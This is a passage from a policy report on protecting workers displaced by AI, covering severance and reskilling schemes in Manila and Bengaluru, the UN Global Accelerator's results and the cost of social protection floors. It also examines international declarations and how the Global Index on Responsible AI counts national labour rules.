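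Despite its name, the fund pays the worker cash and does not enrol her in a course. The payment is 15 days' wages, so an agent who earned 25,000 rupees a month would receive 12,500 rupees, or less than $150. That is under a third of what BRAC's vocational course in Uganda cost per trainee, and she would probably need the money for rent and food first. The payment is also no larger for someone who needs a long course.

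| | Manila, after four years | Bengaluru, after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly wage | 25,000 pesos | 25,000 rupees |
| Compensation from the employer | 100,000 pesos | 50,000 rupees |
| Insurance or reskilling payment | 20,000 pesos | 12,500 rupees |
| Total, in months of wages | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The Bengaluru total excludes the Employees' State Insurance scheme, which has offered some members half their former earnings for up to 90 days. This allowance is a temporary measure that the government has to keep renewing. Before the new codes, the scheme covered only employees who earned up to 21,000 rupees a month, so the agent in the example would not have qualified.

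An Indian employer can avoid paying into the reskilling fund by using fixed-term contracts, because the Code does not treat the expiry of such a contract as retrenchment. The worker may still be entitled to a gratuity, a lump sum that the new codes make available after one year of fixed-term service.

### State rules and the permission to dismiss

The central government's rules apply only to certain employers. EY's *Draft rules published by central government under labour codes* (2025) mentions railways, mines, oil fields and major ports. Private call centres would normally come under their state government, which has to set up its own reskilling fund and rules. In May 2026, states still had to finalise their rules before the codes could work fully, according to Outlook Business (2026). An agent in Bengaluru therefore depends on whether Karnataka has set up its fund and rules, and the central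 fund does not guarantee her a payment.

Large employers covered by the Code's permission rules must ask the government for permission at least 60 days before they retrench anyone. The threshold has risen from 100 workers to 300. As DLA Piper notes, this requirement concerns factories in particular, so it may not protect call-centre staff. Where it applies, it could delay dismissals long enough for workers to look for other jobs, but a firm that expects a refusal may also hire fewer people.

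India's construction welfare boards left large sums unspent, which is a reason to track payments as well as contributions. The most useful figure would be the share of retrenched workers who are paid.

### What employers and workers' groups want

The Philippine outsourcing industry wants to move into more complex services. IBPAP's outgoing president, Jack Madrid, described a shift from expanding the workforce to developing its skills (Newsbytes.PH). BIEN, a network of Philippine outsourcing workers, has campaigned for a law that would strengthen their job security and their right to organise. The two aims are compatible, but better training alone would not help an agent negotiate over which tasks are automated.

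Indian employers have long sought easier rules on dismissal, and the higher threshold for government permission partly meets this demand. The main national union federations oppose the new codes and went on strike over them in July 2025. Later that month, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, announced about 12,000 job cuts. NITES, an organisation of IT employees, asked the labour ministry to intervene, and a union in Karnataka complained to the state labour department. The company blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason, so its workers would have struggled to claim a benefit that required proof of displacement by AI.

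In The Straits Times, Punongbayan proposes that the government and IBPAP first identify jobs trainees can realistically enter, then judge courses by placement, retention and earnings. He also wants firms to offer paid apprenticeships if AI takes over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. Apprenticeships could help graduates who have never had a job, but firms might need public money to offer them because competitors can hire the people they train.

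## The Global Accelerator and the cost of universal protection

Separation pay in Manila or Bengaluru does not help freelancers or graduates who never found a job. The UN's main programme for extending protection to people outside such schemes is the Global Accelerator on Jobs and Social Protection for Just Transitions. A "just transition" is a change in the economy, such as a move away from coal, that does not leave workers to bear the losses.

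The Accelerator began in September 2021, mainly as a response to the pandemic. The United Nations' *Implementation Strategy* sets the goals of helping countries create 400 million decent jobs and extending social protection to the 4 billion people who then had none. The Accelerator funds advisers, studies and small joint programmes rather than paying benefits itself, in the hope that governments will then pass laws and find much larger sums from their own budgets, development banks and donors.

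### How a country takes part

A government usually joins the Global Accelerator by sending a letter of commitment from a senior minister. UN staff then visit to consult ministries, employers and unions, and analysts review existing policies. The government uses their work to write a roadmap, which lists the reforms it wants and how it might pay for them. This process can take less than a year or more than two. Albania committed in August 2023 and endorsed its roadmap in June 2024. The Philippines committed in March 2024 and approved its roadmap in June 2026.

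The ILO leads the support team, which also includes the FAO, UNICEF, UNDP, UN Women and the World Food Programme. World Bank country offices run some programmes jointly with UN agencies, and the Asian Development Bank is helping Uzbekistan carry out a new social insurance law.

Much of the Global Accelerator's early work is preparation, as in Namibia. Two ministers and the head of the planning commission chair the top committee there, with a steering committee and a technical team below it. The results for 2024–25 include training workshops, a working group on pensions and a study of the informal economy, according to UN Namibia's *Namibia Country Highlights 2024-2025* (2026). UN Namibia's *Global Accelerator Progress Report 2024-2025* (2026) lists unemployment protection as something to develop in 2026, so workers who lost their jobs in 2025 would have had no new benefit to claim.

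### Where AI appears in the plans

The UN strategy mentions rapid technological change but does not discuss AI replacing workers. UN agencies endorsed it in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It treats the digital economy mainly as a source of new jobs, some of which AI can now do.

The same gap is harder to explain in newer plans. Human Resources Online's *Philippines approves roadmap to equip workers for digital and green economy shifts* (2026) describes a plan centred on construction and transport, with no mention of the country's outsourcing workers. These workers might still benefit from the plan's broader aims, which include wider social insurance membership and universal coverage by 2028.

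The funding offered in 2026 has no strand for AI either. The Joint SDG Fund's *Global Accelerator and M-GA Launch Third Funding Round* (2026) announces up to $21 million. The World Bank's part of the round is for climate change and for "fragility, conflict, and forced displacement", where "displacement" means being driven from one's home rather than losing a job.

The Joint SDG Fund, which pools donors' money for UN agencies to spend together, finances some work on AI outside the Accelerator. In Kenya, it supported a course on AI and digital government that has enrolled more than 1,000 public servants. The course teaches them to use AI but provides no income to workers replaced by it.

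The most relevant parts of the Accelerator are its reforms of unemployment benefits. Albania plans to reform its unemployment insurance, Uzbekistan is modelling the cost of unemployment benefits, and UN and World Bank staff have done groundwork for unemployment insurance in Georgia. A dismissed clerk could claim such a benefit whether or not AI caused the dismissal, but none of these governments designed its reform for AI.

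### What the Accelerator has delivered

In its first progress report, the Global Accelerator (2024) set targets for the end of that year. The table compares those targets and the original goals with later results.

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Countries committed | 25 by the end of 2024 | 17 in December 2024, 19 by February 2026 |
| Roadmaps adopted | 16 by the end of 2024 | 3 endorsed by December 2024, 7 by the end of 2025 |
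| Money for technical support | $600 million over 2022–25 | $49.7 million in approved programmes |
| People newly covered | 4 billion | 1.1 million, including some employment support |

Official announcements make progress on roadmaps seem clearer than it is. In May 2026 the Joint SDG Fund stated that eight governments, including those of Colombia, Nepal and Rwanda, had endorsed their roadmaps. In June, its *Turning commitments into impact* (2026) listed these three among the countries still finishing theirs.

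The portfolio grew from $27.7 million for 14 countries in February 2025 (Joint SDG Fund, 2025) to $49.7 million for 45 programmes in 27 countries (Joint SDG Fund, 2026), or about $1.8 million per country. About half of the $49.7 million comes from the Joint SDG Fund and the rest from UN agencies, the World Bank and governments. These are approved budgets, so actual spending may be lower.

The comparison with $600 million is slightly unfair, because that budget also included UN agencies' separate projects, but the shortfall is still very large. By 2024 the Accelerator was describing $600 million as a target for 2030.

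### How much of the coverage is its own work

It is unclear whether all 1.1 million people gained social protection. In her foreword to the Fund's annual report, Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed writes that they did. Elsewhere, the report refers to "social protection and employment services", so some may have received only help with finding work or training.

Coverage was also rising before the Accelerator began. The share of the world's population with at least one social protection benefit rose from 42.8 per cent in 2015 to 52.4 per cent in 2023. Allowing for population growth, that is more than 100 million additional people a year. Even if all of the 1.1 million gained coverage because of the Accelerator, they would be about 1 per cent of the average annual increase.

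Many of the larger numbers are projections:

- Uzbekistan's social insurance law is expected to cover 5.8 million more people. This is probably the Accelerator's strongest case, since UN agencies helped to design the law, but workers will gain only as employers enrol them and pay contributions.
- Malawi's draft bill on workers' compensation would extend legal protection to 4.2 million workers. It deals with injuries and illness caused by work, so it would not help a clerk replaced by software.
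- Cambodia aims to train 1.5 million young people from poor households.

Paraguay has already added 250,000 jobs, but this figure covers the whole economy and counts from 2023. Paraguay joined the Accelerator in February 2024 and had yet to write its roadmap. Many of these jobs therefore cannot have resulted from the programme.

The Accelerator's effect is hard to isolate by comparing member countries with similar countries that did not join, because the UN strategy looks for partners that have already extended coverage or raised spending. Their coverage might well have grown faster anyway. Several countries had also only begun to collect baseline figures by February 2026, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Accelerator's 19 pathfinder countries highlight emerging results and good practices* (2026). At the meeting it describes, a Cambodian labour official said it was hard to separate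 the Accelerator's contribution from wider reforms.

The Joint SDG Fund cites independent evaluations that praise the Accelerator for getting UN agencies to work together. This is useful, but no published independent evaluation appears to have measured the Accelerator's effect on how many people are covered.

### What a basic floor would cost

In a brief for the UN's 2025 conference on development finance, the ILO (2025) estimated that providing a social protection floor for everyone in low- and middle-income countries would cost an additional $1.4 trillion a year, or 3.3 per cent of these countries' combined GDP. The floor consists of essential health care and a basic cash benefit for children, mothers of newborns, people with severe disabilities, older people and the unemployed.

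Such estimates multiply the number of people without a benefit by the amount each should receive, then add the totals for all groups. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the benefit. Suppose a country with a GDP of $10 billion has 600,000 older people without a pension. Paying each of them $10 a month would cost $72 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of GDP. Paying each $40 a month would cost 2.9 per cent.

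The gap varies widely around the average of 3.3 per cent. Excluding health care, it is 0.7 per cent of GDP in upper-middle-income countries, 2.3 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 19.8 per cent in low-income countries, according to Houngbo. Houngbo (2024), in *Statement by Mr. Houngbo*, puts the gap in low-income countries with health care included at 52.3 per cent of GDP, or 310 per cent of their governments' current total spending. This implies that total government spending in these countries is about 17 per cent of GDP (52.3 / 3.1).

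The table applies these averages to a low-income country roughly the size of Malawi, with 20 million people and a GDP of $10 billion.

| | Share of GDP | Amount per year | Per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All current government spending | 16.9% | $1.69 billion | $7.00 |
| Additional cost of the cash benefits | 19.8% | $1.98 billion | $8.30 |
| Additional cost with health care | 52.3% | $5.23 billion | $21.80 |

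The cash benefits would cost more than the government spends on schools and clinics combined. They come to only about $8 a month per person, but the government's budget is very small.

### The dispute over the 19.8 per cent

Some researchers think the ILO's estimate for low-income countries is far too high. Kidd, Athias and Claxton (2025), in *Universal social security is feasible in low-income countries*, argue that it has misled many people into thinking these countries cannot afford universal benefits without foreign aid. The ILO (2025) defended its estimate the next month, but Kidd and Athias (2025), in *Continuing the debate*, were not persuaded.

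Their organisation, the consultancy Development Pathways (2025), later estimated that introducing the benefits immediately would cost 2.65 per cent of GDP across all low- and middle-income countries, fairly close to the ILO's 3.3 per cent. But the two averages may not measure the same thing, since the ILO's includes health care and the consultancy's covers only basic tax-financed social security. The two organisations disagree most about the poorest countries.

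Both sides could be partly right. A government does not have to begin with the full social protection floor, and a small pension for the oldest people might cost well under 1 per cent of GDP. A universal scheme this limited would be affordable, but it would leave out most of the floor, including support for unemployed people.

In its reply, the ILO also puts the low-income gap at $552.3 billion for 25 countries, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 19.8 per cent of GDP. Together, the two figures imply a combined GDP of $2.8 trillion, or about $112 billion per country. Most of these economies are much smaller, so the amount may be in dollars adjusted for local prices. At market exchange rates, low-income countries' combined GDP is roughly $600 billion, and 19.8 per cent of that is about $120 billion.

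### Falling aid

Foreign aid could not fill the gap even before the recent cuts. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that aid fell by 7.1 per cent in 2024. The Joint SDG Fund puts the fall in 2025 at 23 per cent, the steepest on record. Together, the two falls left aid more than a quarter below its 2023 level by 2025. Donors have yet to report totals for 2026.

Aid was a little over $200 billion in 2024. After the 2025 cut, all of it would cover less than an eighth of the $1.4 trillion gap. It could cover the $120 billion for cash benefits in low-income countries only if donors gave up most of what they now spend on health, food, refugees and everything else.

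Governments have nevertheless raised their targets. At two UN meetings in 2025, they committed to extending social protection coverage by at least 2 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 1.2 points between 2015 and 2023. In low-income countries, where coverage was 9.7 per cent in 2023 and had barely risen since 2015, covering everyone would take about 45 years even at the faster pace.

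The World Bank has its own target of supporting 500 million people, half of them women, through social protection programmes by 2030. That equals about 13 per cent of the 3.8 billion people who have no coverage. But programmes can also improve benefits for people who already have some, so reaching the target would not necessarily reduce the number without coverage by that many.

### Proposals for international funding

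In 2012 two UN human rights experts, Olivier De Schutter and Magdalena Sepúlveda, proposed a Global Fund for Social Protection. It would help the poorest countries pay for a basic floor of social protection and would insure their schemes against shocks too large for one government to handle. The International Labour Conference asked the ILO in 2021 to explore such a fund, but governments have not created one. The Accelerator, which began a few months later, offers advice and start-up money instead.

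The insurance element could suit displacement by AI, although it was designed for other shocks. If foreign clients automated their call centres within a year or two, a country could face a sudden rise in claims while losing export income and tax revenue. An international fund could pay the excess claims for a limited period. Like the World Bank's automatic trigger, it would need a rule for deciding when a loss was large enough to qualify.

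Houngbo has suggested using special drawing rights, reserve assets that the IMF issues to its members, mostly to rich countries that don't need them. Rich countries could pass these on, and the UN hoped in its strategy that some would reach the Accelerator's members through an IMF trust. But the trust makes loans, which are poorly suited to funding permanent benefits.

Cheaper debt would help more directly. If the country in the table owed 60 per cent of its GDP and creditors cut the interest rate by 2 percentage points, it would save $120 million a year. That would pay for the $10 pension and leave $48 million, but the whole saving is only 6 per cent of the cost of all the cash benefits.

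### Paying at home or abroad

The best argument for national financing is that aid can be cut while benefits have to continue. If donors had agreed to pay half the cost of the cash benefits in the table, they would be paying $990 million a year. If they then cut that by 23 per cent, the government would have to find $228 million, more than an eighth of its current budget, or stop paying people who had come to rely on the money. ILO standards also give the state the main responsibility for social protection. Malawi's finance ministry has a phased plan that combines more domestic revenue with new social insurance and climate finance, partly to become less dependent on donors.

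Supporters also argue that social protection stimulates the economy. The Joint SDG Fund's *Building the Case for the Global Accelerator on Jobs and Social Protection* claims that each dollar spent adds two to five dollars to GDP within two and a half years. The Accelerator's first progress report cited a study that found a smaller effect, a median of $1.52 across 42 countries. Either figure may justify the spending, but neither means that the spending pays for itself through tax revenue. If a government collects 15 per cent of GDP in tax, an extra $1.52 of GDP brings in about 23 cents.

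National financing is realistic for most of the countries where AI threatens many office jobs, because these are mainly middle-income. If AI displaced 200,000 workers in a lower-middle-income country with a GDP of $50 billion, paying each of them $60 a month for a year would cost $144 million, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. Closing the country's whole gap in cash benefits would cost $1.15 billion. The government could support the displaced workers without closing the whole gap, provided it had a way to identify and pay them.

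Low-income countries have fewer office jobs at risk, but they have almost no means of supporting workers who lose them. Their governments could start with small benefits funded from their own taxes, and Kidd and colleagues are right that a very large cost estimate is no excuse for doing nothing. But building the full floor within a generation would require outside money on a scale that donors are now moving away from.

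## International declarations and the national rules that followed

While donors have been cutting aid, governments at international meetings have continued to make promises about AI and work. These promises are easier to check if they include a number, a deadline, a sum of money or a duty to report progress, but most lack at least three of the four. The national rules written since deal far more with training and the use of AI at work than with income after a job ends.

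### What the BRICS labour ministers promised

BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, China, India and South Africa. In a declaration agreed in Brasília on 25 April 2025, its labour ministers accepted that some workers may lose their jobs to AI (BRICS, 2025). They committed to policies that identify the risk of displacement early, provide "comprehensive unemployment protection" and retraining, and improve job matching. The World Bank proposed a similar package more than a year later.

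The declaration doesn't specify how large a benefit should be, when it should start or who should report on it. Ministers promise to work on "allocating adequate resources" but name no sum, and each country is to respond according to its own needs and circumstances. India could therefore argue that its small reskilling fund already meets the promise, although parliament provided for the fund years before the declaration.

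The ministers make a weaker promise to informal workers. They want women to have access to unemployment protection, along with maternity leave, health care and pensions. But their discussion of social security for informal and low-income workers mentions old age, ill health and accidents at work, not job loss. They also suggest that people displaced by AI could return to work through self-employment, although self-employed people often lack insurance.

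The most concrete measure is a Social Protection Observatory, through which BRICS countries are to share good practice, including on benefits that expand during a shock. The Observatory pays no benefits itself, but it could help officials design a rule that expands benefits when job losses rise.

The ministers met again in Hyderabad in July 2026. According to the ILO's *Building partnerships for decent work* (2026), they concentrated on social protection and formalisation, women's employment, skills, and the use of digital technology to run labour markets. They adopted another declaration and set up BRICS CONNECT, a voluntary network for training officials and exchanging experience.

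The ILO's new convention on platform work is one test of these promises. In Brasília the ministers said they would aim to guarantee protection for platform workers. A year later China, Indonesia and South Africa voted for the convention, while India abstained. Brazil has since asked its Congress to ratify it.

### Promises by the UN, the G20 and the G7

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital technology and AI, in September 2024. In it, governments commit to develop retraining by 2030 for workers in occupations affected by digitalisation and automation. The Secretary-General is to report on progress, and the General Assembly is to review the Compact in the session that starts in September 2027. The Compact sets no target for the number of workers trained. A government could meet the commitment with a few small courses, whether or not anyone found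 a job afterwards.

At their Johannesburg summit in November 2025, G20 leaders adopted a target of cutting the share of young people who are not in employment, education or training by a further 5 per cent by 2030. This could matter for graduates who cannot find work. But the target covers youth unemployment from any cause, and it is modest, since a 5 per cent cut would lower a share of 20 per cent to 19 per cent.

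India's AI summit in February 2026 also ended in a voluntary declaration, which gives no worker a right to income or training.

The G7 group of rich countries has gone further than BRICS on reporting. It asked the ILO and OECD to report on its members' progress under its action plan on AI at work, which they did in the *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use*. The compendium lists policies that governments chose to mention in a questionnaire, and does not independently check whether those policies work. Even so, BRICS has no equivalent for its promises to displaced workers.

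Two UN bodies have recommended ways to influence which jobs AI replaces. In its *Human Development Report 2025*, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) wants governments to build a "complementarity economy", in which AI mostly assists people. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, recommends in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that workers help design AI tools and that governments use research funding, public purchasing and tax incentives to favour tools that complement labour. The tax incentives would be difficult to apply for the same reason as a tax on AI, since one call-centre program can both assist workers and replace them.

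### How the Global Index on Responsible AI counts national rules

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed what governments in 135 countries have done at home. Researchers in each country looked for public evidence from 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025. They found 376 frameworks and 828 government initiatives on what the index calls responsible AI, which ranges from children's rights to the environmental effects of data centres.

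A framework can be a law, regulation, strategy, policy or guideline. It doesn't have to be binding, but drafts don't count towards the coverage figures. An international declaration counts only if it is legally binding within the country, so the BRICS promises would not qualify.

Labour protection is one of 17 policy subjects in the index. Adams and colleagues found that 39 countries, or 29 per cent, had a framework on it, and 72 had one on reskilling. The table converts their regional percentages into numbers of countries. The last column includes countries that took some action on labour protection without having a framework.

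| Region | Countries assessed | Labour protection framework | Reskilling framework | Government action on labour protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 25 | 25 | 14 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| Africa | 39 | 2 | 13 | 1 |
| Middle East | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Caribbean | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Canada and the United States | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
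| Total | 135 | 39 | 72 | 30 |

In Europe and in South and Central America, as many countries have labour protection frameworks as reskilling frameworks. The preference for reskilling over protection comes almost entirely from Africa, Asia and the Middle East. In Africa, 13 countries have a policy on reskilling and only two, or 5 per cent, have one on labour protection.

Of the 39 countries counted as having a framework, 21 are European Union member states. The researchers accepted three EU regulations, on AI, online services and personal data, as evidence of labour protection in every member state they assessed. Only 18 of the other 114 countries, or about 16 per cent, have a framework.

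In the Global South, the share is 13 per cent. Adams and colleagues define this group using a UN list of developing economies that includes rich countries such as Singapore and Uruguay, so the figure for low- and middle-income countries alone could be a little higher or lower. Fifteen countries have added labour protection since the index's first edition in 2024, but only five of them (Colombia, Ethiopia, Mexico, Moldova and Peru) are low- or middle-income.

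Most frameworks in poorer countries are also voluntary. Where Global South countries had a framework on a subject in the index, it was non-binding in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent in the Global North. A guideline may persuade a large employer that cares about its reputation, but a worker can't enforce it in a labour court.

### What the labour protection frameworks contain

Few of these frameworks deal much with job loss. Of the 39 countries, 35 address discrimination by AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal or staff management, and 34 require some openness about how employers use AI to manage people. Only Chile, Mexico, Singapore and Uruguay address workers' right to organise and bargain over changes AI brings, and they do so specifically for platform workers.

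Ethiopia is one of the two African countries in the count, apparently because of its 2024 law on personal data. The law requires employers to tell staff about automated decisions and profiling, and it lets people contest decisions made by software alone. This would help a bank clerk whom a program had wrongly rated as unproductive. If the bank's managers replaced her department with AI, she could not use the data law to contest it, because people made the decision. She would have to rely on the notice and severance rules in ordinary labour law.

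Adams and colleagues say governments should protect workers from harms that include displacement. But in their published results on labour protection, they don't report how many countries provide income support, severance pay or re-employment help to people who lose work because of AI. The count of 39 therefore can't be read as the number of countries that protect displaced workers.

The index's scores are an even poorer guide. Government policy makes up 60 per cent of each country's score out of 100 for labour and skills. The policy part is an average of three indicators, two of which concern training and general knowledge of AI. The Dominican Republic, which has no labour protection framework according to the index, scores 48 for labour and skills, while Mexico, whose binding law on platform work the index singles out for praise, scores 33. The labour protection indicator has a weight of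 only 4 per cent in the overall score, which also covers four other areas.

### What counts as evidence of implementation

Researchers found evidence that governments had put about 18 of the 39 labour protection frameworks (46 per cent) into practice. The average for all subjects is 55 per cent.

The standard of proof is low. An inspectorate that fined employers would count, but so could a training course, an awareness campaign or an advisory group. Across all the subjects, 70 countries had run courses or workshops to implement a framework, whereas 28 had an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring results. (Elsewhere in the index the last two figures are 29 and 25, so small differences between such counts don't mean much.)

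Brazil is one of the 12 Global South countries whose governments have taken any action on labour protection. Its labour ministry set up a working group to study AI's effect on employment, and a public research institute held a hearing on AI and the job market. Both could lead to better policy, but neither has given dismissed workers money or rights against their employers.

In other cases the 46 per cent figure may make implementation look worse than it was. Researchers relied on public evidence, which is scarce where ministries publish little. They also judged implementation country by country, even when the framework was an EU regulation. In September 2025, most of the EU AI Act's duties for employers who use AI to hire, monitor or dismiss staff did not yet apply, so national authorities had little to enforce.

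Two forewords to the index try to explain the gap between policy and practice in poorer countries. Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, argues that governments are short of money, infrastructure, technical staff and bargaining power with technology companies, so low implementation does not simply reflect a lack of ambition. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, puts most weight on bargaining power, arguing that governments can't easily regulate technology they depend on and can't replace.

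Limited bargaining power with technology companies explains weak rules on foreign AI systems better than it explains weak protection against job loss. A government can make a local bank give notice or pay severance without the cooperation of an American software company, but it needs labour inspectors, courts and employers who can afford to pay. Unemployment benefit requires a working insurance fund. Opp's points about money and staff therefore seem more relevant to displaced workers than bargaining power does.

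Dhar also criticises funders of AI policy work, including foundations like his own. He thinks they favour courses and conferences because these are easy to measure and few people object to them. This may help explain why reskilling policies outnumber labour protections by almost two to one. Training also costs governments less than a permanent benefit and places fewer demands on employers than a limit on dismissals. Adams and colleagues warn that training can shift the burden of adapting to AI onto workers. Their objection is stronger because most retraining programmes do little to raise employment.

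### Ordinary labour law and the limits of the count

A count of AI frameworks misses laws that protect workers without mentioning AI or automated decisions. For instance, the South African and Philippine rules on dismissal for technological reasons are decades old but apply equally when the new technology is a chatbot.

Suppose one country has unemployment insurance that pays a dismissed clerk half her wage for six months, under a law that never mentions AI. Its neighbour has no unemployment insurance, but has published a guideline asking employers to explain their hiring software and has held a workshop on it. Under the index's rules, the neighbour could count as having both a framework and evidence of implementation, and the first country as having neither, even though the clerk would be much better off in the first country.

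The index partly accounts for general conditions through a separate indicator, based on outside data, that measures how far countries comply with labour rights. This indicator affects the scores but not the count of 39 countries.

The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (July 2026) covers the G7, the European Union and selected Latin American economies. In most of the six policy areas it examines, governments deal with AI mainly through existing labour policies rather than separate AI rules. This supports the objection that counting AI frameworks understates legal protection, at least in countries with established labour law.

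The OECD review also finds that policies aimed specifically at AI are most developed for skills and for helping firms adopt the technology, while measures on privacy, transparency and accountability are still taking shape. This supports one of the index's main findings, the preference for training, which was based on different methods and a different group of countries. The review's six areas include non-discrimination, workplace safety and social dialogue, but not income support for people who lose their jobs.

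Its conclusion about existing policy is harder to apply to the poorest countries. In Germany or Chile, a dismissed worker can claim unemployment insurance whatever the cause of her dismissal, so the absence of a special AI rule may matter little. In low-income countries, almost nobody has a legal right to unemployment benefits, so the count leaves out much less protection. Africa's 5 per cent understates the continent's existing labour law, but it probably isn't misleading about how little a displaced worker there would receive.

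*Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026) summarises a survey of 78 public employment services in 75 countries by the World Association of Public Employment Services (WAPES), the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD. Only 38 per cent of the countries provided the full range of services, including both income support and labour market programmes. The survey covered only countries that have a public employment service, so the worldwide share is probably lower. Governments in the other 62 per cent would have to add functions to their employment services before using them to deliver the World Bank's single support package.

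Governments may also have concentrated on AI's use at work because workers have noticed it there first. *Voices of change* (2026) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, managers, unions and business associations in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico. The interviews covered call centres, design, writing and software development. The paper reports that use of generative AI in the region was still limited, and that the tensions it had created concerned the pace of work and the quality of jobs. Rules on algorithmic management fit those complaints. But interviews of this kind can easily miss graduates who were never hired, and rules for people in work do not help those graduates.

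### Ethics guidelines and international labour standards

Companies, professional bodies and governments have also written hundreds of ethical guidelines for AI. In October 2026 two ILO researchers, Jordi Agustí-Panareda and Daniel Samaan, published a working paper on how these guidelines relate to labour standards. The paper cites a finding that more than 60 per cent of the guidelines reviewed discuss AI in connection with work, but fewer than 20 per cent mention the ILO or its standards. Human Resources Director reports that these figures come from an earlier review of 245 guidelines by Samaan and other colleagues.

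The earlier review, *Governing AI in the World of Work*, used language models to sort the guidelines' contents into seven themes. Work was not one of them, although most of the guidelines raised concerns about it. The researchers then used Google's Gemini to check how each guideline dealt with work. A small number referred indirectly to the basic rights that the ILO promotes, such as freedom from discrimination, without naming the organisation.

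Agustí-Panareda and Samaan compared the principles of AI ethics with those behind the ILO's standards and found considerable agreement on justice and avoiding harm. The clearest difference was in collective bargaining. They saw no real equivalent in AI ethics, because the guidelines mostly treat people as individuals. A bank following these guidelines might have to explain to a clerk why software gave her a low rating. It would be much less likely to have to negotiate with her union before buying software that could replace the whole department, the kind of consultation Houngbo wants.

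The ILO has an interest in this argument, since its own researchers are measuring how often others cite it. A missing citation is also weak evidence of missing protection. A guideline can forbid discrimination without naming a convention, and naming one places no legal duty on a company. The finding matters more for governments that model their own AI policies on such guidelines. If they copy a text that leaves out bargaining, notice and severance pay, their labour ministries will have to add them.
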